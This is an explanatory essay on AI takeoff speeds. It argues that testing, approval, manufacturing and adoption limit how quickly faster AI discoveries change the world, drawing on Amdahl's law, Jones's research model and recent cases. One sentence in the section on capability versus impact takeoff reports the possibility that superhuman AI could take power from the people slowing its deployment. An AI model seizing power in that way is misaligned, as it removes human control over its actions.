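# How deployment speed limits the effect of faster AI discoveries, and what this means for AI takeoff

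## What takeoff means, and the stages between a discovery and daily life

AI takeoff is the period in which artificial intelligence goes from roughly human ability, or modest influence, to far beyond it. People who study the future of AI have argued for many years about how long that period will last and how much warning there will be. Much of the argument is about how fast AI systems can improve, especially once they do the work of improving AI. How fast the rest of the world can adopt their discoveries is a separate question. A new drug, alloy or battery doesn't change anyone's life until people have tested it, approved it, made it in quantity, installed it and got used to it. Some of those steps take years for reasons that have little to do with intelligence.

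For example, on November 20, 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, announced that he and the company's model Claude had proved the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture from 1859 that bears on how the prime numbers are spread among the whole numbers. Williams (2026), in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem*, reports that the proof runs to 17 million lines of Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step of a mathematical argument. By the next day, independent mathematicians had run it through several Lean checkers. Romero (2026), in *AI Just Cracked the Hardest Problem in Mathematics. It Will Change Everything*, called the event as historic as it gets, and Euronews asked in the headline of *AI just cracked the biggest maths problem of all time* (2026) what it means.

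For most people, the proof was just a news item in the weeks that followed. They went to the same jobs and took the same medicines as before. Romero could still be right about mathematics. But the proof is about as favourable a case for rapid use as one could find, since a computer could check it in a day and nobody has to build a factory to use it (any practical uses of AI's mathematical results will mostly come through software). Even so, mathematicians do not yet have an argument they can follow. Romero notes that Alpöge's attempt at a readable version passed 250,000 pages. A new material or medicine has much further to go than a checked proof before it changes daily life.

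### Two ways to time a takeoff

How these delays affect takeoff depends on what is being timed, and people define takeoff differently. *Distinguishing definitions of takeoff*, a catalogue of the meanings in use, reports that people who argued for a "slow" or "fast" takeoff often meant something quite different when pressed for a definition. Two definitions have become standard.

The older one comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014). Bostrom starts the clock when a machine first reaches human-level general intelligence and stops it when a machine is radically superintelligent, which is to say far beyond the best human minds. As the reading-group guide *Superintelligence 6* summarises the chapter, a slow takeoff on this measure lasts decades or centuries, a moderate one months or years, and a fast one minutes to days. Bostrom models the process with a simple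 ratio:

rate of change in intelligence = optimization power / recalcitrance

Optimization power is the effort that goes into making the system smarter, and recalcitrance is how strongly the system resists that effort. Bostrom expects effort to rise once AI reaches human level, first because the achievement attracts money and talent, and later because the AI passes what he calls the crossover, after which it does most of the work of improving itself. He also expects recalcitrance to hold steady or fall, so he thinks a fast or moderate takeoff is more likely than a slow one. The guide questions this with good reason, because developers would probably have used up several of his sources of easy improvement, such as buying more hardware or having the machine read the whole internet, on the way to human level. Either way, the formula describes how an AI project improves its own product and doesn't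 cover hospitals, mines or building sites.

Paul Christiano, who works on making AI systems do what people intend, proposed a different measure in 2018. AI Impacts' *Precedents for economic n-year doubling before 4n-year doubling* (2020) gives his wording. Christiano looks at world output, the value of everything the world produces in a year, and calls takeoff slow if output doubles over some complete four-year interval before the first one-year interval in which it doubles. If the one-year doubling arrives with no four-year doubling before it, takeoff is fast. The same rule applies at other lengths, with an eight-year doubling ahead of a two-year doubling and so on. (Christiano himself expects the slow kind, on the ground that somebody will build a cruder and still very useful AI before the powerful one.)

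Even a "slow" takeoff would be fast by historical standards. World output grows at about 3 percent a year, which doubles it in a little over 23 years. To double in four years, it would have to grow by 19 percent a year, and it has never come close to that. During its best sustained run, the boom after the Second World War, growth averaged about 5 percent a year and a doubling took about fourteen years. China's economy at its fastest grew at around 10 percent a year and took seven years to double.

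A takeoff that is slow in Christiano's sense can still be over quickly. Suppose the annual growth rate starts at 3.1 percent and doubles every year, to 6.3, 12.5, 25, 50 and finally 100 percent. This takeoff counts as slow because output multiplies by 2.2 over the four years before the final year, yet it takes only five years to go from ordinary growth to an annual doubling.

The definition does capture whether growth steps up through intermediate speeds, and by that measure history mostly fits "slow". AI Impacts, a research group, searched estimates of past world output for any doubling in *n* years that had no earlier doubling in 4*n* years or fewer. It found two apparent cases. Output doubled in the 6,000 years up to 4,000 BC, around the beginnings of farming, probably without having doubled in any 24,000 years before that. It then doubled between 4,000 and 3,000 BC, having never before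 doubled in 4,000 years or fewer. These two exceptions are weak evidence, because estimates of world output in 4,000 BC are close to guesswork and AI Impacts acknowledges that the earliest records are sparse. Every later acceleration, including the Industrial Revolution, meets the definition of slow.

### Gradual is not the same as slow

Christiano's rule shows how one word can mix up two properties: how many years a change takes, and whether it is gradual or discontinuous. A gradual change passes through intermediate levels that people can observe, while a discontinuous one jumps past them. Generative adversarial networks, a family of image generators, went from crude black-and-white faces in 2014 to near-photographs in 2018. Each research group improved a little on the one before, so the change was gradual even though it took only four years. One can also imagine the reverse, in which a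 field stands still for forty years until a single project leaps ahead.

In *“Slow” takeoff is a terrible term for “maybe even faster takeoff, actually”*, the LessWrong writer Raemon reports having long assumed that "slow takeoff" meant one that takes more calendar time, and expects policymakers to make the same mistake. Raemon argues that, if anything, a gradual takeoff should tend to arrive sooner, because useful early systems help to build later ones, while in a discontinuous takeoff nobody applies AI seriously to AI research until near the end. *Davidson on takeoff speeds* makes the same point by comparing two curves of AI ability over time. The "slow" curve climbs steadily while the "fast" one stays low before it shoots up, so the slow curve is higher at every date.

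The Davidson of that title is Tom Davidson, who in 2023 wrote a long report for the foundation Open Philanthropy on how quickly AI might cover the last stretch to human level. His model contains no jumps. More computing power and better algorithms let AI perform a few more tasks, the new abilities speed up research on chips and software, and the cycle repeats. He measures the time from AI that could readily automate 20 percent of cognitive tasks, weighted by their economic value in 2020, to AI that could readily automate all of them. Across 10,000 simulations the median was 2.9 years, with one run in ten below about ten months and one in ten above twelve and a half years. Many of the inputs were guesses, as Davidson acknowledges, so it would be a mistake to rely on the exact figure, but the model shows that a takeoff can be fast without any discontinuity.

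Smooth technical progress can even fail Christiano's test. The post *A slow takeoff might still look fast* divides the economy into a part that AI drives and everything else. As an invented example, if AI drives 1 percent of output at first, that part quadruples every year, and the rest grows at 3 percent, then total output grows by 6 percent in the first year, followed by 14, 42 and 113 percent. It more than doubles in the fourth year, and no four-year doubling has come first. The AI part grew at the same rate throughout, but for most of that time it was too small to have much effect on the total.

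### Capability takeoff and impact takeoff

The two standard definitions measure different things. Bostrom's covers capability takeoff, meaning changes in what AI systems can do, including systems that a company has built but not released. Christiano's covers impact takeoff, meaning changes that AI causes in the world, such as in output, health or physical technology. Davidson makes the same distinction in the slides that accompany his report, *What does a compute centric perspective say about AI takeoff speeds?*. Two forecasters could predict the same events and still disagree about whether takeoff was fast. If an AI went from human level to far beyond it in a week, inside one laboratory, and world output then took a decade to reach its first four-year doubling, takeoff would be fast by Bostrom's definition and slow by Christiano's.

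Davidson's own measure belongs on the capability side because it concerns the tasks AI can readily automate, whether or not organisations actually automate them. By "readily" he means that organisations would profit from making the necessary changes to their work and could make them within a year if they treated this as a priority. His model also assumes no lag between developing an AI and deploying it, and he accepts that its growth figures are therefore too high. In the real world, he expects delays to make impact takeoff slower than capability takeoff. He makes one large exception for AI well above human level, which might remove the delays by speeding up deployment or by taking power from the people holding it back. Much of the impact could then come suddenly.

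*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a study for the research organisation RAND, distinguishes three stages. First, a capability exists, probably only inside the company that developed it. Then people build it into widely used products and workflows. Only later does it measurably affect productivity, jobs or the balance of power between states. According to the study, computer scientists tend to forecast the first stage and economists the last, so a researcher who expects human-level AI by 2030 and an economist who expects no major effect on labour until 2045 may both be right.

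In a 2023 survey of AI researchers that the RAND study cites, the median respondent expected machines to outperform humans at every task by 2047, but expected the full automation of labour only in 2116. Wording surely explains some of that 69-year gap, because respondents gave very different dates even to questions that sound nearly alike, but I find it hard to believe it explains all of it. Both forecasts also predate most of what AI can now do.

 

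Electric power raised productivity across American manufacturing only two to four decades after factories took it up. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor draw on this precedent to argue that AI will spread at the pace of earlier general-purpose technologies. But ChatGPT had 100 million users within two months of its launch, which leads Sarma and colleagues to warn against assuming that delays will be as long for AI as they were for earlier technologies. However, ChatGPT's users already owned the computers and phones they needed, whereas factory owners had to buy motors and rearrange their buildings around them.

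### From an idea to ordinary use

Deployment is everything between a discovery and its ordinary use, and the deployment lag is the calendar time it takes for one discovery. For a physical product the chain looks roughly like this:

| Stage | What happens | Economists' term |
|---|---|---|
| Idea | A person or an AI system proposes something that should work | Invention |
| Laboratory test | Researchers make a little of it and measure it | Invention |
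| Trial | Users try it on a small scale in real conditions | Innovation |
| Approval | Regulators, insurers or large customers accept it as safe enough | Innovation |
| Manufacture | Factories make it in quantity at a price people will pay | Innovation |
| Installation | Workers fit it into vehicles, buildings or networks | Diffusion |
| Adoption | Firms, public bodies and households choose it and change their habits | Diffusion |

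The terms in the last column go back to the economist Joseph Schumpeter. Invention produces something that works at least once. Innovation turns it into a product that somebody can buy. Diffusion is the spread of that product through firms, public bodies and households. In everyday speech, people use "innovation" for all three, so it is easy to hear of an invention and assume that the other two stages will soon follow. Real projects also don't always follow the table's sequence. A failed trial sends the work back to the laboratory, companies often start building a factory before the product is approved, and software skips several stages.

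In a hypothetical example, an AI system spends a weekend searching millions of candidate crystal structures and finds a new battery cathode (the electrode that takes up lithium as the battery discharges) that could give electric cars 50% more range. A human group might have needed ten years and some luck to find it. This stage is nearly all thinking, and more computing power makes more thinking possible.

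Then someone has to make the material. Making a few grams takes powders, a furnace and some days, and a robot can do the work around the clock. Finding out how long the material lasts is harder to speed up. If a carmaker wants battery cells that survive 1,000 cycles, and each cycle of charging and discharging takes six hours, the test takes 6,000 hours, or 250 days. Testing 500 cells at once still takes 250 days. Faster charging shortens the test but wears the cells in a different way. Intelligence does help, since a good enough model might predict a cell's performance at the thousandth cycle from its first fifty. But with an unfamiliar material, researchers would want to check that prediction against cells that had completed all 1,000 cycles.

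In the trial, engineers build full-size battery packs, put them into a few hundred cars and test them through a winter and a summer and on bad roads. Cold chambers and shaking tables can replace part of this testing, as long as the engineers know which conditions to imitate. Approval depends on the consent of safety authorities, who want to see how a cell behaves when crushed, overheated or short-circuited. An AI system could prepare the application in an afternoon and answer every question the same day, but officials would still have to decide how much risk drivers and their neighbours should bear, or consent to let the AI decide.

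Manufacturing scales production from grams to thousands of tonnes. It takes refined ingredients, kilns, a building, a grid connection, permits and people who know how to run the line. New problems appear at this scale, because a large kiln heats the middle of a batch less evenly than a small laboratory furnace does. Better planning could save months and prevent expensive mistakes, but it can't supply a mineral that no mine yet produces in quantity. If the kiln maker has a two-year backlog, production has to wait.

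Once factories are producing the cells, carmakers still have to redesign their models around them, and drivers have to buy the cars. If a car lasts fifteen years, owners replace about one in fifteen each year. Even if every new car had the new battery from the first day, it would take seven or eight years for half the cars on the road to have it. A big enough improvement might persuade some people to scrap a working car early, but a household with four years left on its car loan has a good reason to wait.

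## How one slow stage limits the speed of the whole

In the battery example, an AI system cut the search for a new cathode from about ten years to a weekend, but the cycling test still took 250 days. Computer engineers ran into the same problem in the 1960s. Extra processors speed up only the parts of a program that can run side by side, and most programs contain some steps that have to wait for the result of an earlier one. Amdahl's law, named after the computer designer Gene Amdahl, gives the program's resulting speed. It applies equally to any process whose stages happen one after another.

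### The arithmetic of a chain

Call the length of the whole project 1, and let *p* be the share of that time that goes on stages AI can speed up. If AI makes those stages *s* times faster, they take *p*/*s* instead of *p*. Everything else still takes 1 − *p*. The project now lasts (1 − *p*) + *p*/*s*, so

speed-up = 1 / ((1 − *p*) + *p*/*s*)

As *s* grows, *p*/*s* approaches zero, and the speed-up approaches but never exceeds 1/(1 − *p*). This limit is 2 if AI can speed up half of the project, and 10 if it can speed up nine-tenths.

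Suppose the path from the start of research to ordinary use takes 12 years, four of them spent on discovery, so *p* is one third. An AI that makes discovery ten times faster cuts the four years to about five months and the whole path to 8.4 years, a speed-up of 1.43. An AI that makes discovery instant saves less than five months more, cutting the path to eight years, a speed-up of 1.5. Halving the other eight years would save as much time as instant discovery, even if human researchers still took four years over discovery.

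As the other stages of a project speed up, a stage that can't be shortened takes up a growing share of the remaining time. *What are the limits to biomedical research acceleration through general-purpose AI?* (Hebenstreit, Convalexius et al., 2025) models a hypothetical 36-month project with 24 months of reading, planning, analysis and writing, and 12 months of laboratory work, including three months of waiting for cells or animals to grow. Based on the largest gains in the published literature, it assumes that future AI speeds up the mental work 100 times and the laboratory work, apart from the waiting, 25 times. Faster mental work alone shortens the project to 12.2 months, and faster laboratory work alone to 27.4. Together they shorten it to 3.6 months, a tenfold speedup. The three months of waiting grow from 8 percent of the project to 83 percent. Most of the eight senior biomedical researchers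 surveyed for the paper thought the assumed speedups were too high. Seven thought so for running experiments, and seven for generating hypotheses.

Amdahl's law assumes a fixed split between the work that gets faster and the work that doesn't. *Modernizing Amdahl's Law* (2026), a paper on computer design, argues that modern machines no longer fit that assumption. It is even weaker for research, where a better result at one stage can shorten a later one. Suppose that, on the 12-year path, three of the eight years after discovery go on a trial that fails and sends the engineers back to their designs. An AI that finds a design good enough to pass first time saves those three years as well as the four years of discovery. The path falls to five years, a speed-up of 2.4. The formula still holds, but *p* was seven-twelfths, not the one-third you would get by adding up the stages labelled "discovery".

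The slow stage can also be a person. In *The Novelty Bottleneck*, Liang (2026) applies the same arithmetic to someone who supervises AI agents. The person has to make the novel decisions in a task, meaning those where the agent can't tell what the person would want. If one decision in twenty is novel, and all decisions took equally long before the agents were used, the work can go at most twenty times faster, however good the agents are at the other nineteen. Better agents may reduce the share of novel decisions, but in this model, unless that share reaches zero, a task twice as large still needs twice as much human attention. Liang concedes that much of this follows directly from the assumptions, and that an agent that learned the person's intentions during a task could escape the limit.

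### Lag and capacity

Amdahl's law gives the time one project takes, but not how many projects can run at once. As a counterpoint, Liang cites Gustafson's law, another rule from computing, under which people with more processors, or more agents, can take on more problems in the same time instead of finishing one problem sooner. Ten laboratories can complete ten year-long experiments in a year, but each experiment still takes a year.

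Published figures for "acceleration" often don't distinguish between producing more results and getting each result sooner. Among the cases that Hebenstreit and colleagues collected is an automated chemistry system that ran 16 samples in parallel and completed 688 experiments in eight days. By hand, at half a day each, the same experiments would have taken nearly a year, so the system produced results about 40 times faster. But 688 experiments make 43 batches of 16, and if the batches ran one after another, each took about four and a half hours. The chemists therefore waited roughly half a working day for any one result, about as long as they would have by hand.

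The same distinction applies to everything that comes after a discovery. Deployment has a capacity as well as a lag. Its capacity is the number of discoveries that can pass through a stage in a year. The table shows what happens in two imaginary economies when AI raises the number of useful discoveries overnight from 1 a year to 10. The first economy has a fixed lag of eight years and can deploy any number of discoveries. The second has almost no lag but can deploy only two discoveries a year.

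| Year after the jump | Deployed that year, 8-year lag | Deployed that year, capacity of 2 | Waiting at year's end, capacity of 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 2 | 8 |
| 5 | 1 | 2 | 40 |
| 8 | 1 | 2 | 64 |
| 9 | 10 | 2 | 72 |
| 20 | 10 | 2 | 160 |

With the fixed lag, nothing changes for eight years, because people are still receiving what researchers found before the jump. Then the full jump arrives. Ten discoveries come into use in the ninth year, and ten more in every year after it. The lag has postponed the discontinuity and done nothing to smooth it. (A lag smooths a jump only if it differs from one discovery to the next. If lags ranged evenly from four years to twelve, the number coming into use would climb steadily from 1 to 10 between the fourth year and the twelfth.)

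With the limited capacity, the number of discoveries deployed each year doubles at once to two and then stays there, while the queue grows by eight a year. After ten years, 80 discoveries are waiting. If the economy takes them in order, one that joins the queue then will wait 40 years. A shortage of capacity therefore produces a lag of its own, which grows over time, so the delay for the first few AI discoveries could be a poor guide to the delay for later ones. If still better AI made 100 discoveries a year instead of 10, the economy would continue to deploy two a year and the queue would grow faster.

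The slow stage need not take discoveries in order, though. Suppose each year's ten discoveries are worth 1, 2, 3 and so on up to 10 points. Two picked at random are worth 11 points on average, while the best two are worth 19. Before the jump, the single discovery each year was worth 5.5 points on average. Choosing the best two therefore raises the yearly benefit about three and a half times instead of doubling it, but this is still far short of the tenfold increase from using all ten. The gain from choosing is much larger if discoveries are very unequal. If one is worth 100 points and the other nine are worth 1 each, a capacity of two lets through 101 of the 109 points, so the limit hardly matters as long as someone can tell which discovery is the most valuable.

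That condition is the weak point, since the slow stage often exists to find out which candidates are good. *Artificial Intelligence and Scientific Discovery* (Agrawal, McHale and Oettl, 2023) models an innovator who has a huge number of possible designs and a predictive model that gives each one a probability of success. Every test costs money. The best plan is to test the most promising designs first, stopping when one works or when the next is too unlikely to succeed to justify the cost of a test. Better predictions raise the chance of finding a design that works and reduce the number of tests needed. But Agrawal and colleagues warn that these gains may not appear without heavy investment in testing capacity.

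Their comparison of two ways to test shows a trade-off between lag and capacity. Testing many designs at once gives a quick answer but includes tests that an early success would have made unnecessary. Testing one design at a time avoids that waste but takes longer, so people who test this way gain the most from faster tests. *Agentic Economies for Autonomous Scientific Discovery* (2026) suggests that laboratory scientists, who know from experience what tends to fail at the bench, could also do some of the sorting by weeding out AI proposals and reordering the rest.

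### Marginal returns to intelligence

Economists use "marginal returns" to mean the extra output from adding a little more of one input while the others stay the same. *Machines of Loving Grace*, an October 2024 essay by Anthropic's CEO, Dario Amodei, applies the idea to AI. An air force that has run out of planes gains little by hiring pilots, and Amodei argues that people should similarly get used to asking how much extra intelligence helps with a given task and over what period. He has in mind millions of copies of an AI system smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most fields, each working at 10 to 100 times human speed. The system has no body but can direct laboratories, robots and people. He rejects both the idea that it would transform the world within days and the idea that it would add very little.

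Amodei names five things that limit what more intelligence can do. The first is the speed of the outside world. Cells and animals grow at their own rate, and many experiments have to run in sequence because each builds on the last. The second is a lack of data. Particle physicists have plenty of clever theories, but accelerators produce too little evidence to choose between them, and a cleverer physicist would have the same problem. The third is intrinsic complexity. In chaotic systems, for example, tiny errors in measuring the present grow into huge errors about the future, so even an extremely capable AI could predict only a little further ahead than today's computers. The fourth is constraints from humans, including laws, habits and the behaviour of governments. Amodei gives nuclear power and supersonic flight as examples of technologies that worked but lost much of their impact to regulation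 or misplaced fear. The fifth is physical laws, such as the speed of light and the minimum energy a computer needs to erase a bit.

Some of these limits will last longer than others. Amodei expects them at first to greatly restrict what intelligence can achieve, and then to loosen as AI helps, for example, to design a bigger accelerator or to replace experiments on live animals with experiments on cells in a dish. He treats only the physical laws as absolute. The marginal return to intelligence therefore depends on the timescale, and a stage that takes eight years this decade may take three in the next. But a new accelerator or a new kind of experiment must itself be designed, built and tested before it can shorten any other stage.

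Critics have challenged Amodei's list of bottlenecks from both sides. The economist Tyler Cowen, in Marginal Revolution's *Dario Amodei on AI and the optimistic scenario* (2024), considers human imperfections and existing laws and institutions more binding than Amodei does, and expects slower progress. A commenter in the LessWrong discussion *dario amodei machines of loving grace* asks how anyone could be confident that there is no way to speed up or get round most of these bottlenecks. That is a fair point, because people's failure to think of a way round is weak evidence that a far more capable mind would also fail. But it counts against treating the limits as permanent, which Amodei mostly doesn't do, so he could accept it and still expect the first years to be slow.

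A more radical view is that intelligence itself has diminishing returns, even with ample data and laboratories. Noah Smith collects several versions of this view on his economics blog, Noahpinion. The AI researcher François Chollet compares becoming more intelligent to making a ball rounder. Once the ball is nearly a perfect sphere, there is little left to improve. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that many real tasks, such as forecasting elections, involve so much chance that trained people are already close to the best possible score. If so, more data or laboratories wouldn't help either, because performance is already near its limit.

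Smith thinks this may be right, but still expects large gains from AI, even if it isn't much smarter than a person. People can make more copies of an AI, whereas the number of human minds depends on the birth rate. With sensors in a factory, AI could gather the thousands of small tricks that skilled workers use and never write down. It might also find patterns too diffuse for any one person to grasp or explain. Copying adds capacity for thinking, which AI is making plentiful anyway. Gathering workers' tricks matters more for deployment, since it could speed up manufacturing, where intelligence alone is less useful.

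### Jones's model of AI in research

Benjamin Jones, an economist at Northwestern University, turned the question about marginal returns into a calculation. Jones (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development*, treats research as a large set of tasks. People do some of them and machines do others, where a machine can be a centrifuge or a telescope as well as an AI system. The effect of better AI then depends on three parameters:

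- γ (gamma), the share of research tasks that machines can do;
- *M*, how productive machines are, on average, at the tasks they do;
- θ (theta), which sets how strongly a weak result on one task holds back the rest.

Theta works by choosing a kind of average. If *r* is the output of each task, the rate of progress is proportional to

(average of *r*^θ)^(1/θ)

With θ = 1 this is the ordinary average, with θ = 0 the geometric mean, and with θ = −1 the harmonic mean. As θ falls further, the result approaches the lowest output. Suppose a project has two equally important tasks, with outputs of 1 and 100. The ordinary average is 50.5, the geometric mean is 10, and the harmonic mean is 1.98. If the 100 grows to infinity, the harmonic mean rises only toward 2. Jones (2026) summed this up as "Bottlenecks kill infinities" in *AI in Research & Development*, a talk at the Federal Reserve Bank of San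 Francisco. Amdahl's law is a harmonic mean of the stages' speeds, weighted by the time each stage used to take.

Jones then gives a laboratory a fixed budget, which it spreads over the tasks so as to make the fastest progress it can. Write *k* for the share of the budget that goes on machines. If machines become λ (lambda) times more productive at the tasks they already do, progress speeds up by a factor of

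(1 − (1 − λ^(−*b*)) × *k*)^(−1/*b*), where *b* = θ/(θ − 1)

For his main example he takes θ = −1, which makes *b* one half. He sets *k* = 1/3 because wages account for about two-thirds of research spending in the United States and other rich countries. Machines that are 1 percent better then make progress about 0.33 percent faster. Larger improvements have proportionally smaller effects. Machines that are ten times better make progress 1.68 times as fast, and machines that are a hundred times better make it 2.04 times as fast. With unlimited intelligence the factor is (2/3)^(−2), or 2.25.

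Amdahl's law would allow a speedup of only 1.5 times if a third of the project became instant. The example reaches 2.25 times because the laboratory can also reallocate its budget. Machine tasks start with a third of the laboratory's money and account for a third of the drag on progress. Once they cost nothing and take no time, removing the drag makes everything 1.5 times as fast. The laboratory can then move the money it has saved to the remaining tasks, which gives them 1.5 times as much funding as before. Multiplying the two effects gives the total speedup of 2.25 times.

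Even that figure requires AI to improve every research machine, including the microscopes and the buildings that house them. If AI does only half of the machine tasks, unlimited intelligence removes a sixth of the drag instead of a third, and the factor falls to (5/6)^(−2), or 1.44.

### Why the last tasks matter most

Much larger gains require AI to take over work that people do now. With θ = −1 and unlimited intelligence across all machine tasks, Jones finds a ceiling of (2/3 × *ρ*)^(−2), where *ρ* (rho) is the share of today's human research tasks that people still do. If AI takes over 25 percent of those tasks, *ρ* is 0.75 and the ceiling is 4. If it takes over 90 percent, the ceiling is 225.

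The ceiling rises so steeply because each additional 5 percent of tasks AI takes over is a larger share of the human tasks still holding research back. The first 5 percent is one-twentieth of those tasks, and automating it raises the ceiling from 2.25 to about 2.5. Going from 90 to 95 percent automates half of the tasks that remain, which raises the ceiling from 225 to 900.

For the same reason, automating more tasks speeds up progress more than improving machines at the tasks they already do. Jones calculates what it would take to make progress ten times faster in a field where machines already do half of all tasks. If people keep more than about half of the tasks they do now, no level of machine intelligence is enough. If AI takes over 60 percent of those tasks, machines need to be around 100 times as productive as they are today, and at 80 percent, only around 10 times. But machines that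 cost only slightly less than human researchers for the same work could take over every task in the laboratory without speeding up progress.

### What Jones assumes

The ceiling of 225 is the product of two factors of 15. When AI has taken over 90 percent of human tasks, the rest account for one-fifteenth of the original drag. Removing everything else makes research 15 times faster, and spending the whole budget on the remaining tasks gives them 15 times as much money. Some tasks can use that money well. A laboratory with 15 times the funds can buy 15 times as many battery testers and try 15 times as many materials in a year. But each material still needs its 250 days, and if the choice of the next material depends on the result of the last, most of the extra testers will stand idle. Jones measures the rate of progress per dollar of research, which is closer to capacity than to lag. A field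 could achieve the full speedup in his formula and still take years to produce its first result.

He also holds wages and the price of machines constant, which is reasonable while research is only about 3 percent of the economy, but less so if AI changes what everybody earns. All his multiples describe the immediate effect. Later gains will be smaller if discoveries get harder to make as a field advances, and he cites evidence that they have, both in the economy as a whole and in computer chips. The model covers only research, so it leaves out the further limits from approval, manufacture, adoption and bottlenecks between sectors of the economy.

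### If tasks can stand in for one another

The results so far depend on θ. The table applies Jones's formula to three values of θ, assuming that intelligence is unlimited and that machines start with a third of the budget. In the first column, the tasks have to be combined in fixed proportions, like wheels and frames in a bicycle factory. In the last column, more of one task can partly make up for less of another.

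| Human research tasks that AI takes over | Fixed proportions (θ far below −1) | Harmonic mean (θ = −1) | Weaker bottlenecks (θ = −1/2) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.5 | 2.25 | 3.4 |
| 25 percent | 2 | 4 | 8 |
| 50 percent | 3 | 9 | 27 |
| 90 percent | 15 | 225 | 3,375 |

At θ = 0 there is no ceiling, and progress speeds up by a factor of λ^*k*. Machines that are a million times better at their present tasks would then make research 100 times faster, compared with just under 2.25 times faster under the harmonic mean (θ = −1). Two forecasters who agree completely about what AI can do could therefore still expect very different rates of progress if they disagree about θ.

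Some economists build models in which the stages multiply. In *AI in Science*, Agrawal, McHale and Oettl (2026) divide research into choosing questions, having ideas, designing candidates and testing them, and multiply the productivity of the four stages to get the productivity of science. Making any one stage ten times more productive then makes the whole ten times more productive, even if the other three don't improve. This is reasonable where AI improves the candidates, because the number of successes in a year equals the number of tests multiplied by the share that succeed. But that share can't exceed 100 percent. If one test in ten succeeds today, better candidates can raise the yield at most tenfold, and after that only more tests will help. Agrawal and colleagues also note that a bottleneck at any stage can lower the productivity of the whole.

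The best direct evidence supports strong bottlenecks. Mohammad Ahmadpoor and Jones estimated θ for hundreds of scientific and technical fields, and found it to be below zero in all of them and about −1 in the median field. However, they compared what research teams achieved with different combinations of people, so applying their estimates to a laboratory with unlimited intelligence at half its tasks is a large extrapolation. A rougher argument draws on much larger improvements in particular tasks. Economists can now run in a minute a calculation that would take a lifetime by hand, but their understanding of the economy hasn't speeded up nearly as much. Microscopes and telescopes improved on the naked eye by a similar margin, and biologists and astronomers still have many unanswered questions. Jones admits that progress in economics is hard to measure, but the gap is so wide that even a poor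 measure would show it.

New machines can also create new work for people. Bronwyn Hall, an economist who commented on the model, points out that computers transformed important tasks in particle physics while people went on doing a large share of the research. If AI has the same effect, the human share will fall more slowly than we would expect from a list of automated tasks. The share that remains will vary by field. Jones accepts that a superhuman AI could enormously multiply progress in pure mathematics and software, where nearly all the tasks consist of thinking. He expects a modest acceleration in drug development and particle physics, where experiments make up much of the work, however intelligent the AI becomes.

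## Testing AI's ideas in the laboratory

Jones expects AI to speed up mathematics far more than drug development, largely because the two fields test ideas differently. A computer can check a proof written in Lean using only the file itself, by confirming that each line follows from earlier ones under a fixed list of rules. This is how mathematicians could check the Riemann proof within about a day. People still have to confirm that the theorem stated in the file is the one they care about, but this step is short.

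A prediction about a protein doesn't come with evidence that it is correct. Suppose an AI system predicts that a certain protein cuts DNA. To test this, biologists order a gene that encodes the protein, put it into bacteria or yeast, wait for the cells to grow, extract and purify the protein, and mix it with DNA. This usually takes weeks, and a negative result may not show whether the prediction was wrong. The protein may not cut DNA, or it may have folded wrongly in the host cell or needed a partner molecule that nobody added. A failed proof is easier to diagnose because the checker gives the line number of the error.

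Drawing on interviews with ten Google DeepMind researchers and engineers, the company's essay *Conjecture Machines* (2026) argues that AI agents have made ideas abundant while tests remain slow and costly, and that the gap between the two is widening in most disciplines. It opens with the example of José Penadés, a microbiologist at Imperial College London, whose team spent most of a decade working out how a family of superbugs spreads antibiotic resistance. In 2024, before the team had published its findings, Penadés described the problem to Co-Scientist, a Google DeepMind agent. Within two days, it returned five possible explanations and listed the team's own first.

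Penadés could recognise the right explanation at once only because his laboratory had already done the experiments. A group with the same five explanations but no results would still have had to test them. Google DeepMind suggests that the insight would have saved the team years, which might be true if the team had spent those years on wrong guesses.

### A growing queue of untested ideas

The best evidence on how common this problem is comes from *AI in Science: Early Insights* (Codreanu, Imas and colleagues, 2026), a study by Google, Google DeepMind and the research group MIT FutureTech. The study combined a survey of 637 scientists in the United States and Britain with 15 million interactions with Google's Gemini models and an inventory of over 2,600 specialised scientific models. Nearly half of the scientists used AI every day. On average they reported saving just under seven hours a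 week, and they put most of that time back into research.

About 44 percent said their main bottleneck had moved over the past two years towards later stages, such as physical experiments and data collection. About 41 percent said their backlog of untested hypotheses had grown. One would expect both changes if AI had increased the supply of ideas faster than laboratories could add capacity to test them.

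The figures have several limitations. Hall, in *Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments*, notes that the researchers recruited scientists through online panels, which may have overrepresented frequent users of AI. "Downstream" also covers more than laboratory work. Gamble (2026), in *The Next Bottleneck in AI for Science*, reports that nearly a quarter of respondents named physical experiments or data collection as their constraint, as did about a third of those in the physical sciences and engineering. The study also did not measure the quality of the untested hypotheses. Mihai Codreanu, who co-led it, told Gamble that many of them seem worth considering. If he is wrong and the hypotheses are weak, leaving more of them untested does little harm to science.

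Scientists spend some of the time that AI saves them checking its output. Almost nine in ten of those who saved time spent more than a tenth of it this way, and 46 percent spent more than a quarter, which is more than an hour and three-quarters for someone who saves seven hours. The share was highest in health and the life sciences. Biologists often have to do an experiment to check a prediction, while mathematicians can check a result by reading a proof or running a program.

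Usage records also show scientists going back over what AI gives them. In *Science at the Frontier*, Liao, Shan and Chatterji (2026) analysed over half a million scientific messages that 1,819 academics had sent to ChatGPT, and found that the academics followed up on the output after about a third of requests. Some of those follow-ups asked for clarification or revision, so the figure isn't an error rate.

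### An enzyme system with no known function

In September 2026, Anthropic announced the first result from its new biology laboratory. The work began with a team of Claude agents searching a database of 1.9 billion clusters of related proteins for new systems built around reverse transcriptases, enzymes that copy RNA into DNA. The search ran for 21.5 hours and 949 agent sessions without human input, according to *Claude found a CRISPR-like enzyme system, and its job is still unknown* (Constantin, 2026). The agents found about 200,000 clusters of the enzymes, scored 3,564 families of possible partner proteins, and filed 19 reports for people to review.

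One report described an enzyme system in viruses that infect bacteria. An AI agent had noticed a run of evenly spaced repeats in the DNA beside an unusual enzyme. The layout resembles CRISPR, the bacterial defence system that biologists adapted for gene editing. Anthropic's scientists then found in the laboratory that the repeats produce a set of distinct short RNAs, but they had not yet shown that the enzyme is active or that it works on those RNAs. Two weeks after the announcement, Anthropic's *Claude discovers a novel enzyme system with CRISPR-like repeats* (2026) still described the system's function as unknown.

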